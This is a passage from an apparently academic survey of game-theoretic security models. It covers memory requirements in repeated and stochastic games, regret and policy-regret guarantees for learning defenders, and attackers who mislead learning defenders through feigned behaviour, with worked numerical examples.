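In one special case, players can keep a short summary without losing anything. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games*, study two players who each have a private type, such as what they value or are able to do. Chance draws the types independently at the start and they never change. All moves are public. For a game with a fixed number of rounds, a player needs only three things to play a strategy that guarantees the value:

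- the probabilities that an observer who knew his strategy would now give to each of his own possible types
- one number for each possible type of the opponent, comparing the payoff so far with what the player could have secured in the whole game against that type
- the number of the round

From the first item, he can tell how much his moves have given away. With the second, he doesn't have to guess the opponent's strategy, as he would to form a belief about the opponent's type. With two types on each side, the summary takes only a handful of numbers, as many in round 100 as in round 2. Li and colleagues tried the method on jamming in an underwater sensor network. The method doesn't apply to the grid or to the network with a secret key, where the hidden facts change during play and the players don't see all of each other's moves.

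### Short memories in repeated games

Other models cap the memory. In the bounded-recall model Ehud Lehrer studied in 1988, a player with recall m chooses each move using only the last m rounds. Players can choose their rule at random, but the rule itself is deterministic, so play eventually cycles. A guard who remembers his last three posts can produce the sequence B A B B B A A A before he has to repeat himself, because each run of three posts occurs in it only once. Recall of m allows a cycle of 2^m, and an opponent who doesn't know which cycle the guard picked has to watch a good part of it to find out. Lehrer proved that in a zero-sum repeated game between players with long recall, the one who remembers more gains a lasting advantage only if his recall is exponentially longer.

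A guard who can make a fresh random choice every night needs no memory at all in such a game.

William Press and Freeman Dyson reached a more general conclusion in 2012, in work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the same game repeats for ever and one player's rule is fixed and uses a short memory, the opponent gains nothing from a longer one. Suppose that the guard's odds depend only on last night's moves, while the attacker consults records of the whole year. Let w be last night's moves and h everything before them. The attacker can replace his odds with their average over all the older histories,

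P(a | w) = Σₕ P(a | w, h) · P(h | w)

and throw the records away. The guard never looked at h, so each pair of moves still follows each w as often as before. The payoff of a night depends only on that night's moves, so the long-run average is the same too. This assumes that the attacker already knows the guard's rule. If he still has to work it out, he needs the records for that.

The last step of the argument fails when a state carries over, because tonight's payoff then depends on the state as well as on tonight's moves. Averaging preserves how often the attacker strikes after each w, but not how often he strikes *in each state*, and the older moves may be his only clue to the state.

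The example with two footholds shows how much this can matter. A strike gains 10 from the second foothold and 1 otherwise, and it leaves the system clean. The defender never does anything, so her memory could hardly be shorter. If the attacker can't see the footholds, his best long-run results are:

| What he remembers | His best rule | Average gain per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Strike with probability 0.39 | 1.70 |
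| His last move | Prepare after a strike; after preparing, strike with probability 0.45 | 1.85 |
| His last two moves | Prepare twice, then strike | 3.33 |

In an identically repeated game, all three rows would be equal. Here the second remembered move nearly doubles the attacker's gain, because with only one he can't tell the first foothold from the second. If he could see the footholds, he would get 3.33 with no memory by striking only from the second one. The state would then be part of w, and the averaging would work again. So the attacker has to remember whatever helps him estimate the part of the state that he can't see.

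### Memory-one rules for a moving defence

Moving target defence shifts protection around so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* builds such defences from zero-determinant strategies, a family of rules that Press and Dyson discovered. A defender who follows one of these rules remembers only the last round, yet she fixes a linear relation between her own long-run average payoff and the attacker's, whatever he does.

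A small example with one guard and two targets, A and B, shows how this is possible. If the attacker chooses the guarded target, both sides receive 0. If an attack on A succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 2. If an attack on B succeeds, the defender loses 2 and the attacker gains 1. After catching the attacker, the guard stays at the same target. After missing him, the guard moves with probability 1/2 to the target that the attacker hit.

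In the long run, the guard must leave A as often as he leaves B. He leaves A after half of the successful attacks on B, and B after half of the successful attacks on A. Successful attacks on A and B must therefore be equally common, however the attacker chooses his targets. For each pair of successful attacks, one on A and one on B, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 3, so the defender's average loss equals the attacker's average gain.

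A defender can control the relation and still do badly. After the guard has caught him, the attacker knows where the guard will be next and can hit the other target without risk. After a success, his next attack has an even chance of succeeding. He therefore succeeds on two nights out of three, and the defender loses an average of 1 a night. If she commits to guarding A with probability 2/3 every night, the attacker expects the same gain from either target, he picks A by the usual convention, and she loses an average of only 1/3 a night. No zero-determinant strategy brings her average loss below 2/3 in this example, because the attacker can always succeed on at least two nights in three and she loses at least 1 each time he does.

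The main argument for these rules is that they are quick to compute. With K targets, finding the defender's best memory-one commitment can take time that grows like 2 to the power K³, while the paper's method takes time that grows like K³. In a simulated network of connected devices, the defender usually lost little by using the faster rule, and for some settings lost nothing. The paper also gives a condition under which a rule of this type matches the best commitment exactly. It requires a target where guarding does not hurt the attacker. In the security games of Korzhyk and colleagues, guarding always hurts the attacker, so only the trivial relation 0 = 0 satisfies the condition.

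The device network does have a carried state, since the cost of moving protection to a device depends on where the protection was before. The paper replaces this cost with its average over all earlier positions, which turns the problem back into a repeated game, and leaves games with a changing state to future work. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2023), an earlier paper on the same idea, has four states, but these are the four possible pairs of moves in the previous round, and the payoffs are the same in all of them, so Press and Dyson's argument still applies. Cheng and colleagues find that the rules work well when the attacker stubbornly returns to a favourite target instead of responding to the defence, since a commitment designed to steer him is then wasted.

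### A game that needs memory although everyone sees the state

So far, memory has mattered only when a player couldn't see something. In the Big Match, a stochastic game Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, both players see the state and all past moves, but one of them still needs memory. In the original, the players guess numbers, but the game is easy to retell as a security problem.

Each day, an intruder and a defender choose at the same time: he is either active or idle, and she either waits or springs a trap. While she waits, she scores 1 on each idle day and 0 on each active day. She can spring the trap only once. If the intruder is active that day, she catches him and scores 1 on that day and every later one. If he is idle, he gets away, and she scores 0 from then on.

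The intruder can hold the defender to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin each day to decide whether to act. If the defender knows when the game ends, she can guarantee 1/2 by springing the trap with probability 1/(k + 1) when k days remain, counting today. With two days left, that probability is 1/3. Her expected total over the two days is then 2/3 × (1 + 1/2) = 1 if the intruder is idle today and 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1 if the intruder is active. With discounting, she doesn't need to know how many days remain. At δ = 0.9, springing the trap with probability 1/11 every day is enough.

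She needs more than a clock if she wants a good average over every sufficiently long period without knowing how long the game will last. If she uses only the clock, her rule fixes in advance the probability that she springs the trap each day. An intruder who knows the rule stays idle until almost all of the total probability is used up, and is active every day after that. Either she springs the trap while he is idle or she almost certainly never does, and her average is close to 0 either way. Without a clock or a memory, she has to use the same probability every day. If it is positive, he stays idle until she springs the trap, and if it is zero, he is always active.

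She needs some kind of record of what he has done, even though each morning, until she springs the trap, she faces exactly the same game as on the first day. If her rule ignores his past behavior, he can wait it out. She has to make the trap more likely when he has been active a lot and less likely when he has been idle. In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a nearly optimal rule of this kind. It uses the running difference between the number of active and idle days, which can grow without limit.

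For decades nobody knew whether a finite memory could be enough. Without a clock, it can't guarantee her more than the lowest possible average payoff in this game. *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2023) proved that a clock and two memory states, or one bit, get her as close to 1/2 as she likes. The strategy divides time into epochs and uses the bit to test, within each epoch, whether the opponent's recent play has been bad for her. An earlier article, *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2021), had shown that a clock and three memory states are enough for every game that has only one state from which play can move on.

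The defender has to keep the bit secret, so it must change at random. If it followed a fixed rule, the intruder could work out its current value from the moves he sees. Hansen and colleagues note that a finite memory with deterministic updates is worthless even with a clock.

*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that no finite amount of memory helps in the Big Match if the opponent can read it. Memory that grows slowly does help, both in the Big Match and in every other stochastic game with finitely many states and moves. The number of memory states needed for near-optimal play over n rounds grows only like log n. The player keeps a counter that sets how patient she is, and each day she plays the optimal discounted strategy for that degree of patience. Good results tend to raise the counter and make her more patient, and bad results tend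 to lower it. In the trap game, she springs the trap less often when she is more patient, so a run of active days makes the trap more likely. The counter needs few values because each change to it happens only with a small probability.

If a defence depends on a secret memory, each backup gives an intruder another place to steal it from. Backups strengthen a defence that stays safe even when the intruder can read its memory, because he has to tamper with several copies to corrupt it. Whether a finite secret memory is enough in every stochastic game was still an open question in 2025.

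### How an attacker can remember without a memory

Letting an attacker see only the last few rounds doesn't work as a model of forgetfulness, because he can leave himself reminders. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) considers such an attacker and rejects the idea for this reason. The paper studies games in which the payoffs depend on the last m outcomes. For example, a hospital suffers more from a privacy violation when there have been others recently.

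Suppose that an attacker sees only the last three nights and wants to remember whether the guard stood at A on the first night. If the guard did, the attacker makes a distinctive move on the second night, which he can see for the next three nights. He repeats the move on the fifth night, just before it drops out of view, and every three nights after that. A year later he can still tell whether the guard stood at A on the first night.

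The window limits how much the attacker can store, but not how long he can store it. With two possible moves a night, his last m moves can hold at most m yes-or-no facts, and he can't freely choose his target on nights when he uses his move as a reminder. Even one stored fact can be enough to do harm, for example if he decides on the first night whether to cooperate with the defender for the rest of the game.

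Blocki and colleagues therefore use an attacker who forgets everything, including reminders, at fixed intervals. This describes temporary staff well, because they leave after a certain number of audits and new people replace them, but it describes a single patient intruder poorly.

When the system's state carries over from one step to the next, the attacker may not need to use moves as reminders, because the state can store the information. For example, the intruder on the power line never had to count how many minutes he had been drifting. His generator's setting showed how far he had got, and the substation voltage showed how far the operator had followed.

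## What can a defender guarantee by learning during play?

In the grid model, all learning happens before play. Lee and colleagues trained each policy in simulation and then fixed it. They only suggested that players might update their beliefs about the opponent during a long encounter.

A policy can also react to events without learning anything. In *Rational Verification in Repeated Security Games*, Phetmanee, Sevegnani and Andrei compute a defence against an attacker who exploits a browser flaw over ten rounds. The defence changes with the attacker's progress, and its expected cost is 28.5, against 45 for the best static defence. The defender knows every payoff and probability from the start, so she is following a plan rather than learning. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the paper's definition allows a static defence to respond to the state, but the static defender in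 its worked example ignores it.

A defender who learns during play starts without knowing what the attacker wants or how he behaves, and revises her choices as evidence comes in. Researchers usually judge her by her regret.

### Regret

Regret is how much less a player earned than the best rule in a comparison set would have earned. The simplest comparison set contains only the rules that repeat one move throughout the game. Suppose that in the two-target game the attacker hits A on 12 nights out of 30 and B on the other 18. A guard who always stood at A would have lost 18, and one who always stood at B would have lost 24. If the defender actually lost 21, her regret is 3, or 0.1 a night. A learning rule is called no-regret if its average regret shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the attacker does.

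In a repeated zero-sum game, a no-regret defender's long-run average loss is at most the value of the game, even if she never works out the equilibrium. If the attacker hits A on a fraction q of the nights, the better of the two fixed posts loses an average of the smaller of 1 − q and 2q a night, which is never more than 2/3, the value of this game. In the long run, the no-regret defender does at least as well as that post. If the attacker plays badly and hits A half the time, the defender's average loss falls to 1/2, whereas a defender who kept to the equilibrium odds would still lose 2/3.

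### Learning from past attacks

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) used this kind of guarantee in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* to argue for reactive security, a practice with a poor reputation. A reactive defender strengthens whatever attackers have already exploited, while a proactive defender looks for weaknesses in advance.

The system is an attack graph. In each round the defender divides a budget B among the edges, and the attacker, who knows the division, picks a path from the entrance and collects the rewards of the nodes he passes. Each edge e on the path costs him d(e)/w(e), where d(e) is the money spent on it and w(e) is its attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. The defender then sees the path, but she never learns the rewards, and she knows of an edge only after an attack has used it.

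Her rule gives each known edge a share of the budget proportional to

β^(−n(e)/w(e))

where n(e) is the number of attacks that have used the edge and β is between 0 and 1. With two edges of surface 1 and β = 0.8, each attack multiplies an edge's weight by 1.25. After three attacks on the first edge and one on the second, the shares are 61% and 39%. A very small β would move nearly the whole budget to the edge attacked most often, so Barth and colleagues start with a moderate value and bring it closer to 1 as attacks accumulate.

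They prove that the attacker's average profit exceeds his profit against the best fixed division by at most

B · √(ln|E| / 2T) + B · (ln|E| + w̄) / T

after T attacks, where |E| is the number of edges and w̄ is the average of 1/w(e). With 20 edges of surface 1, the margin is 16% of the budget after 100 attacks and 4% after 1,000. They prove a similar result for the attacker's return, meaning his payoff divided by his cost, but it takes much longer to apply. If three of those 20 edges leave the entrance, the theorem needs about 276,000 attacks before it guarantees a return within 10% of the best fixed plan's.

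The proof evaluates the fixed plan against the attacks the learner actually faced, although the attacker might have chosen different ones against that plan. This is not a problem here, because the defender cares only about the attacker's profit, and an attacker free to respond to the fixed plan could have earned at least as much as those attacks would have earned against it.

A learner can also beat a planner who misjudges the attacker's goal. Suppose two targets are worth 1 and 10 to the attacker, and the defender has a budget of 9. A planner who expects the attacker to maximise profit spends the whole budget on the target worth 10, which leaves a profit of 1 at either target. But an attacker who maximises return on investment will attack the target worth 1, because it is undefended and costs him nothing to attack, so his return is infinite. Barth and colleagues' learning rule is the same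 for both kinds of attacker, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one he faces.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- no single attack is catastrophic
- the defender can move her budget freely
- she can reconstruct each attack afterwards
- the attacker's cost rises in proportion to her spending
- every attack starts again from the entrance

The first and last assumptions matter most for long intrusions. An edge has no protection until someone attacks it, so the defender has to survive at least one attack on every weak point. Although a path may have many steps, the attacker keeps nothing from one path to the next. An intruder who quietly builds up footholds over months and is first seen at the final strike violates several of these assumptions.

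### When low regret means a poor result

Regret becomes misleading when the attacker reacts to the defender and the defender's losses aren't simply the attacker's gains. Blocki and colleagues give the example of a police chief choosing between high and low inspection on roads where drivers may speed.

| | Drivers speed | Drivers don't speed |
|---|---|---|
| High inspection | police 0.19, drivers 0 | police 0.7, drivers 0.8 |
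| Low inspection | police 0.2, drivers 1 | police 1, drivers 0.8 |

Low inspection gives the police a higher payoff in both columns, so any no-regret rule will end up almost always choosing it. Drivers who notice this will speed, and the police will get a payoff of 0.2 a day.

Suppose instead that the chief commits to high inspection one day in five, at random. A driver then expects 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from speeding, the same as from not speeding. If drivers break ties in the chief's favor, as is usually assumed, nobody speeds and the police get 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94.

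Ordinary regret ranks these two results the wrong way round. The chief who earns 0.94 has a regret of 0.06 a day, because low inspection would have earned 1 against drivers who weren't speeding. The chief who earns 0.2 has no regret, because high inspection would have earned only 0.19 against drivers who were speeding. The calculation changes the inspections but holds the drivers' behaviour fixed, even though the inspections caused that behaviour.

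Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can even achieve low regret by provoking the opponent. If a move leads the opponent to make every option equally bad in the next round, a learner who keeps repeating that move does terribly but has almost no regret. Low regret can also accompany low payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used by Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, two no-regret learners end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each, but their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the length of the game.

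One remedy is to compare the defender's results with those of the best commitment, taking into account how the opponent would respond to each commitment. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) defines regret this way. If drivers know the current odds and care only about today, the chief can find the right commitment without knowing their payoffs. She announces a 50% chance of high inspection, then 25%, and sees no speeding at either. She then announces 12.5%, and drivers speed. By halving the remaining range each time, she reaches 20.3% within a week. Compared with committing to 20% from the first day, she loses about 2.3 in total during the search and 0.001 a day after that.

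More moves and more kinds of opponent make the search much harder. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) shows that in some games any learner's regret grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. For a more favourable setting, it gives an algorithm whose total regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the range also relies on drivers responding honestly to each day's odds. An attacker who knows the defender is learning may prefer to give her false evidence.

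### Attackers who react and then forget

Tourists don't know the local inspection odds, so they can only watch for police cars and adjust, and they leave after a week. Blocki and colleagues designed a measure of regret for opponents like these.

Bounded-memory games are stochastic games whose state is the list of the last m outcomes. An outcome is a signal that both players see, such as today's inspection level. Its probability may depend on today's moves but not on anything earlier. When m = 0, the game is an ordinary repeated game.

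A k-adaptive attacker forgets everything at the end of each window of k + 1 rounds. If k = 0, he is oblivious, meaning he never reacts to the defender. If k is infinite, he never forgets.

To compute k-adaptive regret, they test each comparison rule against a hypothetical attacker. At the start of every window, he has the real attacker's history. Within the window, he reacts to the comparison rule exactly as the real attacker would have done. The regret is

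max over f in S of [average payoff of f] − [average payoff of the defender's rule]

where S is the comparison set and both averages are against the hypothetical attacker.

Suppose that each tourist stays seven days. One kind drives legally on the first day, and after that speeds unless there has been a high inspection during the stay. Another kind also speeds on the first day. The best the police can do is to inspect heavily on the day each tourist arrives:

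| Police rule | Careful on day 1 | Speeds on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High inspection on day 1, then low | 0.96 a day | 0.88 a day |
| Always low | 0.31 a day | 0.20 a day |

The rule earns more against at least the first kind of tourist than committing to inspect one day in five earns against fully informed drivers, because a single inspection keeps that tourist honest for the rest of the week.

Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to do as well as the best rule in S against any k-adaptive attacker. It divides play into long blocks, follows one rule from S throughout each block, and shifts probability towards the rules that earned more. Over T rounds with N comparison rules, its average regret is less than

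(m + 4√(N ln N)) / T^(1/4)

The m appears because each block starts in the state the previous block left, and that state can distort the new block's payoff only until m new outcomes have replaced the old ones.

This bound shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. With ten rules and m = 7, it takes almost five billion rounds to fall below 0.1. The algorithm may learn much faster than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The problem is much worse if S contains every fixed rule from states to moves, because seven two-valued outcomes make 128 states and 2^128 rules, and the algorithm has to keep a weight for each rule.

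No fast algorithm can fully solve this unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems thought to be intractable. Blocki and colleagues prove this by encoding a logic puzzle as a game. The puzzle is to set many variables to true or false so as to satisfy as many clauses as possible, where each clause names three variables and fails for one of their eight combinations. In each phase of the game, an oblivious attacker secretly picks a clause and asks the defender to set the variables one at a time. The defender earns a reward if one of her choices satisfies the clause. Random choices satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, and earlier work had proved that doing reliably better is intractable even when a nearly perfect answer exists. A fast learning algorithm with low enough regret would do better, which would imply NP = RP.

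This result applies when the defender sees only the outcomes. If she also sees the attacker's moves and he is oblivious, Blocki and colleagues have a reasonably fast algorithm that reduces her average regret to any fixed small level above zero. Against attackers who react, exact regret minimisation is again intractable, and they left open whether a fast approximate method exists.

### A chance that comes only once

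In bounded-memory games, the effect of a mistake on the state disappears after m rounds. In a general stochastic game, the effect may last forever, and then no learner can guarantee vanishing regret, even against an oblivious attacker. Blocki and colleagues prove this with a game in which the defender can enter a permanently good state only if both players make the right moves in the same round.

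Suppose that each night the defender either patrols, which earns her 1/2, or watches a back door, which earns her nothing. The intruder has decided in advance either to use the door once or never to use it. If she is watching when he uses it, she catches him and earns 1 on every later night.

If the intruder never comes, watching every night earns 1/2 a night, so a no-regret defender must watch on a smaller and smaller fraction of nights. On some night, therefore, she is almost certain not to be watching. An intruder who knows her rule comes on that night and never again. A defender who always watched would have caught him and averaged nearly 1 in the long run, but the learner almost certainly averages no more than 1/2. Nothing she learned beforehand could have warned her, and she cannot catch him later because he does not return.

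The defender can still guarantee 1/2 by patrolling every night, but she can't match the best rule in hindsight, because trying one rule may permanently remove the chance to benefit from another. Many real intrusions have this feature. For example, a defender who learns only after an attacker steals a secret that she should have watched the archive can't get the secret back.

### Letting the whole history change

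Arora, Dekel and Tewari's answer to the problem with ordinary regret is policy regret, which compares the player with a rule that she could have followed from the first round, against an attacker who would have reacted to it all along. Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on every move so far. If the player's moves are X₁, X₂ and so on, then

policy regret = E[ Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

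Ordinary regret replaces only the current move Xₜ with y and keeps the earlier moves unchanged. Policy regret corresponds to k-adaptive regret with an infinite window.

No defender can keep policy regret low against every attacker. Whatever learning rule she uses, she makes some first move with positive probability p. An attacker can make her lose 1 in every later round if she opened with that move, and nothing otherwise. Her expected loss is then p times the number of later rounds, while playing any other move in every round would have lost nothing. Her ordinary regret is still zero, because her move in each later round doesn't affect her loss in that round.

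Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any ordinary learning algorithm to an attacker who remembers only the defender's last m moves. The defender repeats each move for a batch of more than m rounds, so that by the end the attacker is responding to that move alone, and gives the algorithm only the batch's average loss. Batches must be long enough that this average isn't mostly the attacker's reaction to the previous move, but short enough to leave the algorithm many chances to learn. Suppose the defender has two moves, the attacker remembers ten rounds, and the loss in each round is between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, batches of about 350 rounds guarantee an average policy regret below 0.09.

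The guarantee still depends on the comparison set. Suppose drivers respond to the inspections they have seen over the last few days. Constant high inspection earns the police 0.7 and constant low inspection earns 0.2, so a chief with low policy regret against these two earns at least about 0.7. She can't count on 0.94 unless the set includes mixed odds. Liu and colleagues make a related criticism of *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), whose comparison set contains only constant moves. Their own comparison rules can respond to history and change over time, but they prove that low regret then requires limits on how much these rules vary and on how strongly all players' behaviour depends on the distant past.

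### Policy regret when the system has a state

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to stochastic games played in episodes. Each episode has H steps and starts from the same state, and the opponent chooses his policy in response to the learner's recent ones. In these games, even an opponent with a short memory can be hard to learn about. If his way of responding can change from episode to episode, the number of episodes the learner needs to learn well can grow exponentially with H. If it stays the same but is otherwise arbitrary, she may have to try every policy she has. With 10 states, 10 steps and 2 moves, there are 2^100 deterministic policies.

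Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree in a given state at a given step, he responds to both in the same way there. In the example, she then has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 responses to learn, and her total policy regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes. The result limits the data she needs but not the computing time, because the algorithms still search through the whole set of policies.

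They argue that consistency is natural for an opponent who pursues his own interests. That is convincing if each step stands alone, but assuming consistency excludes a typical multi-step attack. In a two-step version of the foothold example, a strike gains 1 without a foothold and 5 with one. Two defenders both do nothing in the first step, but only one cleans the system before the second. A far-sighted attacker who knows their policies uses the first step to gain a foothold against the defender who doesn't clean, and strikes at once against the one who does. A consistent attacker would have to make the same first move against both, because the defenders' first moves are the same.

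*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games in which both sides see only part of the state, as in the grid model. The algorithm keeps the set of models that fit the data so far, follows the best policy for the most favourable of them, and drops that policy as soon as the data contradict the model. Policy regret again grows like the square root of the number of episodes, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The guarantee requires that the learner's observations reveal differences between candidate models within a short time, and that the opponent's response change smoothly with the learner's policy as the opponent would perceive it, given what he has seen.

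This condition is looser than consistency, but it also rules out the attacker in the foothold example. If two of the learner's policies are identical up to and including a certain step, the opponent must make the same move against both at that step, even if the policies differ later. In both models, every episode also starts afresh, so an intruder can't keep a foothold from one episode to the next. The square-root guarantees therefore cover attackers who adapt to the defence, but not attackers who time their preparations around what the defender will do later.

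### Revising the model during play

A defender can also learn by keeping several possible models of the game and updating their probabilities. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a company network. The state is the number of compromised servers. At each step, the attacker either waits or tries to compromise another server, and the defender either waits or restores all the compromised servers, which interrupts service. The defender sees only the alerts from her detection software, while the attacker sees everything. The chance of a successful break-in, the pattern of alerts and other features of the game may change without notice to either player.

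Each player holds a conjecture, a probability distribution over possible models. The defender also has one about how many steps ahead the attacker plans, so she learns something about her opponent's reasoning, much as Lee and colleagues had proposed. At each step, a player does the following:

1. updates the conjecture by Bayes' rule, using the latest observations
2. draws one model at random from the updated distribution
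3. looks ℓ steps ahead in that model, assuming a simple base strategy after that, and makes the first move of the best plan

A defender who looks only a few steps ahead avoids computing an equilibrium, which Hammar and colleagues found intractable for networks of realistic size. They prove a bound on how much the look-ahead improves on the base strategy. The bound includes the factor 2δ^ℓ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor and ℓ is the number of steps the defender looks ahead. At δ = 0.99, this factor falls from 198 for one step to 73 for 100 steps, so a patient defender has to look very far ahead before the bound becomes tight.

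They also prove that the conjectures converge to the models that best fit the data. This is weaker than converging to the truth, because the player may not be considering the true model. Suppose that break-ins succeed with probability 0.3, but the defender considers only 0.2 and 0.5, and initially thinks them equally likely. Suppose also, for simplicity, that she can count attempts and successes. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, Bayes' rule gives odds of 224 to 1 in favour of 0.2. She is almost certain of a figure that is a third too low, and more data of the same kind will make her more certain. In the steady state that Hammar and colleagues describe, both players act optimally given their conjectures, which may be wrong in this way.

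To test the method, they ran ten types of intrusion on a working copy of a network with 64 virtual servers and built simulations from the measurements. The learned defence adapted when conditions changed and converged faster than current reinforcement-learning methods. The attacker in this model knows the defender's conjectures and how far ahead she looks, which makes the test harder than most real situations. But the theorems don't bound her regret, so they don't show how much she might lose by considering the wrong set of models.

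## Can an attacker mislead a defender who learns?

The police chief in the speeding example found the right inspection rate within a week because drivers responded honestly to each day's odds. Now suppose one haulage firm runs nearly all the traffic on the road and will keep using it for years. When the chief inspects heavily with probability p, the firm earns 1 − p a day by speeding and 0.8 by driving legally. At 12.5% it would earn 0.875 by speeding, but it tells its drivers to obey the limit. The chief concludes that 12.5% is enough to deter them and tries 6.25%, then 3.1%, then 1.6%. She sees no speeding at any of them, so she settles on 1.6%, and the firm speeds from then on.

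Over the six days of the search, the firm earns 4.80 by pretending, compared with 4.89 for honest responses. On every later day it earns 0.98 instead of 0.80, so it recovers its loss on the first day after the search. The police then get about 0.2 a day instead of 0.94. If the chief restarted her search whenever speeding returned, the firm could cheat only one day in seven, and the police would average 0.84.

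The chief's estimate carries over from one day to the next, as the voltage on the power line does. An attacker can accept a loss now to shift that estimate, as with any other state that carries over. The drift-and-strike attack exploited an operator's fixed reaction, so the intruder had no estimate to corrupt.

### Hiding what the attacker wants

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, study an attacker with a private type, which sets what each target is worth to him. Chance draws the type once, with odds that the defender knows. At every step the defender places her guards while the attacker picks a target, and then each sees what the other did. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

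P(type | attacks) ∝ P(type) · ∏ₜ P(attack at step t | type, history before t)

The factors in the product come from the attacker's strategy, so what the defender learns from an attack depends on how honest she thinks he is. His best strategy also depends on how she will interpret his attacks. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's at every point that play can reach, and the defender's belief follows from the strategy the attacker actually uses.

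In the two-target game, suppose the attacker is equally likely to be one of two types. One gains 2 at A and 1 at B, as before, and the other gains 1 at A and 2 at B. The defender loses whatever he gains. On the first night, the guard is equally likely to be at either target. An honest attacker attacks the target he values more and expects to gain 1. A defender who assumes he is honest believes this attack reveals his type. She then guards his preferred target with probability 2/3, which limits his expected gain to 2/3 a night.

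An attacker who prefers A can attack B first. He expects to earn only 1/2 that night, but afterwards the guard favours B and leaves A open two nights in three, so attacking A earns him 4/3 a night on average. These later attacks don't reveal his preference, because at those odds an attacker who preferred B would expect 2/3 from either target.

A defender who expects deception allows for the possibility that the first attack is meant to mislead her. In the equilibrium for two nights, both types of attacker choose their first target by tossing a coin, so she learns nothing about his type from the attack. She still guards the attacked target with probability 5/8 on the second night, because this makes honesty and pretence equally profitable for him. In a long game, an attacker who wants to hide his type has to choose targets almost as if he had no favourite. Each target is then worth 1.5 on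 average, and a guard who covers half the attacks limits him to 0.75 a night.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's total over two nights | Attacker's average per night in a long game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns and assumes honesty | Honest | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Learns and expects deception | Deceptive | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Learns and assumes honesty | Deceptive | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| Never learns | Hits his favourite | 2.00 | 1.00 |

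Over two nights, even the defender who falls for the trick does better than one who never learns. From the third night on she does worse, because she keeps guarding the wrong target.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that a game of this kind always has an equilibrium in which both players' strategies depend only on past attacks. The guards' earlier positions give no information about the attacker's type and don't affect later payoffs, so the players can ignore them. With five targets and one guard, two steps can produce 625 histories of both players' moves but only 25 histories of attacks.

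To find an equilibrium, the researchers combined the conditions for both players' best replies into a single optimisation problem. Its minimum value is 0, which occurs only at an equilibrium. The problem is hard to solve, and although two-step games with ten targets were manageable, a three-step game with five took more than 24 minutes.

They then measured how often the attacker lies, that is, hits a target that isn't his best choice for the current step. In games with random payoffs, he lied most when the defender was initially unsure of his type, since a belief close to certainty is hard to shift. He lied more when there were more targets and less when the defender had nearly enough guards for all of them. With three steps instead of two, he lied somewhat more often at the first step, because he had longer to profit from the lie.

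Nguyen and colleagues also compared the first three pairings in the table, using three-step games with five targets and two attacker types. When the defender wrongly assumed that the attacker was honest, he gained a lot and she lost a lot. Both effects were much smaller when she expected deception. To get this protection, the defender needs a correct list of the attacker's possible types and their probabilities, and enough time to compute the equilibrium.

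An attacker who plans ahead doesn't always gain from deception. In a version of the game where the defender announces her odds of guarding each target before each attack, the researchers proved that honest play can be an equilibrium in the smallest case, with two targets, two attacker types and one guard. They consider this some justification for earlier work that assumed myopic attackers, though they haven't extended the proof to larger games.

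### Pretending to make mistakes

Some defenders estimate how an attacker chooses, without trying to identify his type. Ranger patrols, for example, have relied on models of poachers who don't always pick the best place for a snare. Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Sequential Manipulative Attacks in Security Games*, use a standard model of this kind, quantal response, in which the attacker hits target n with probability

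e^(λUₙ) / Σₘ e^(λUₘ)

Here Uₙ is the attacker's expected payoff at target n under the current patrol, and λ measures how rational he is. At λ = 0 he picks targets at random, and at a very high λ he almost always picks the one with the highest expected payoff. Before each step, the defender finds the λ that best fits all earlier patrols and attacks, then chooses the best patrol against an attacker with that λ.

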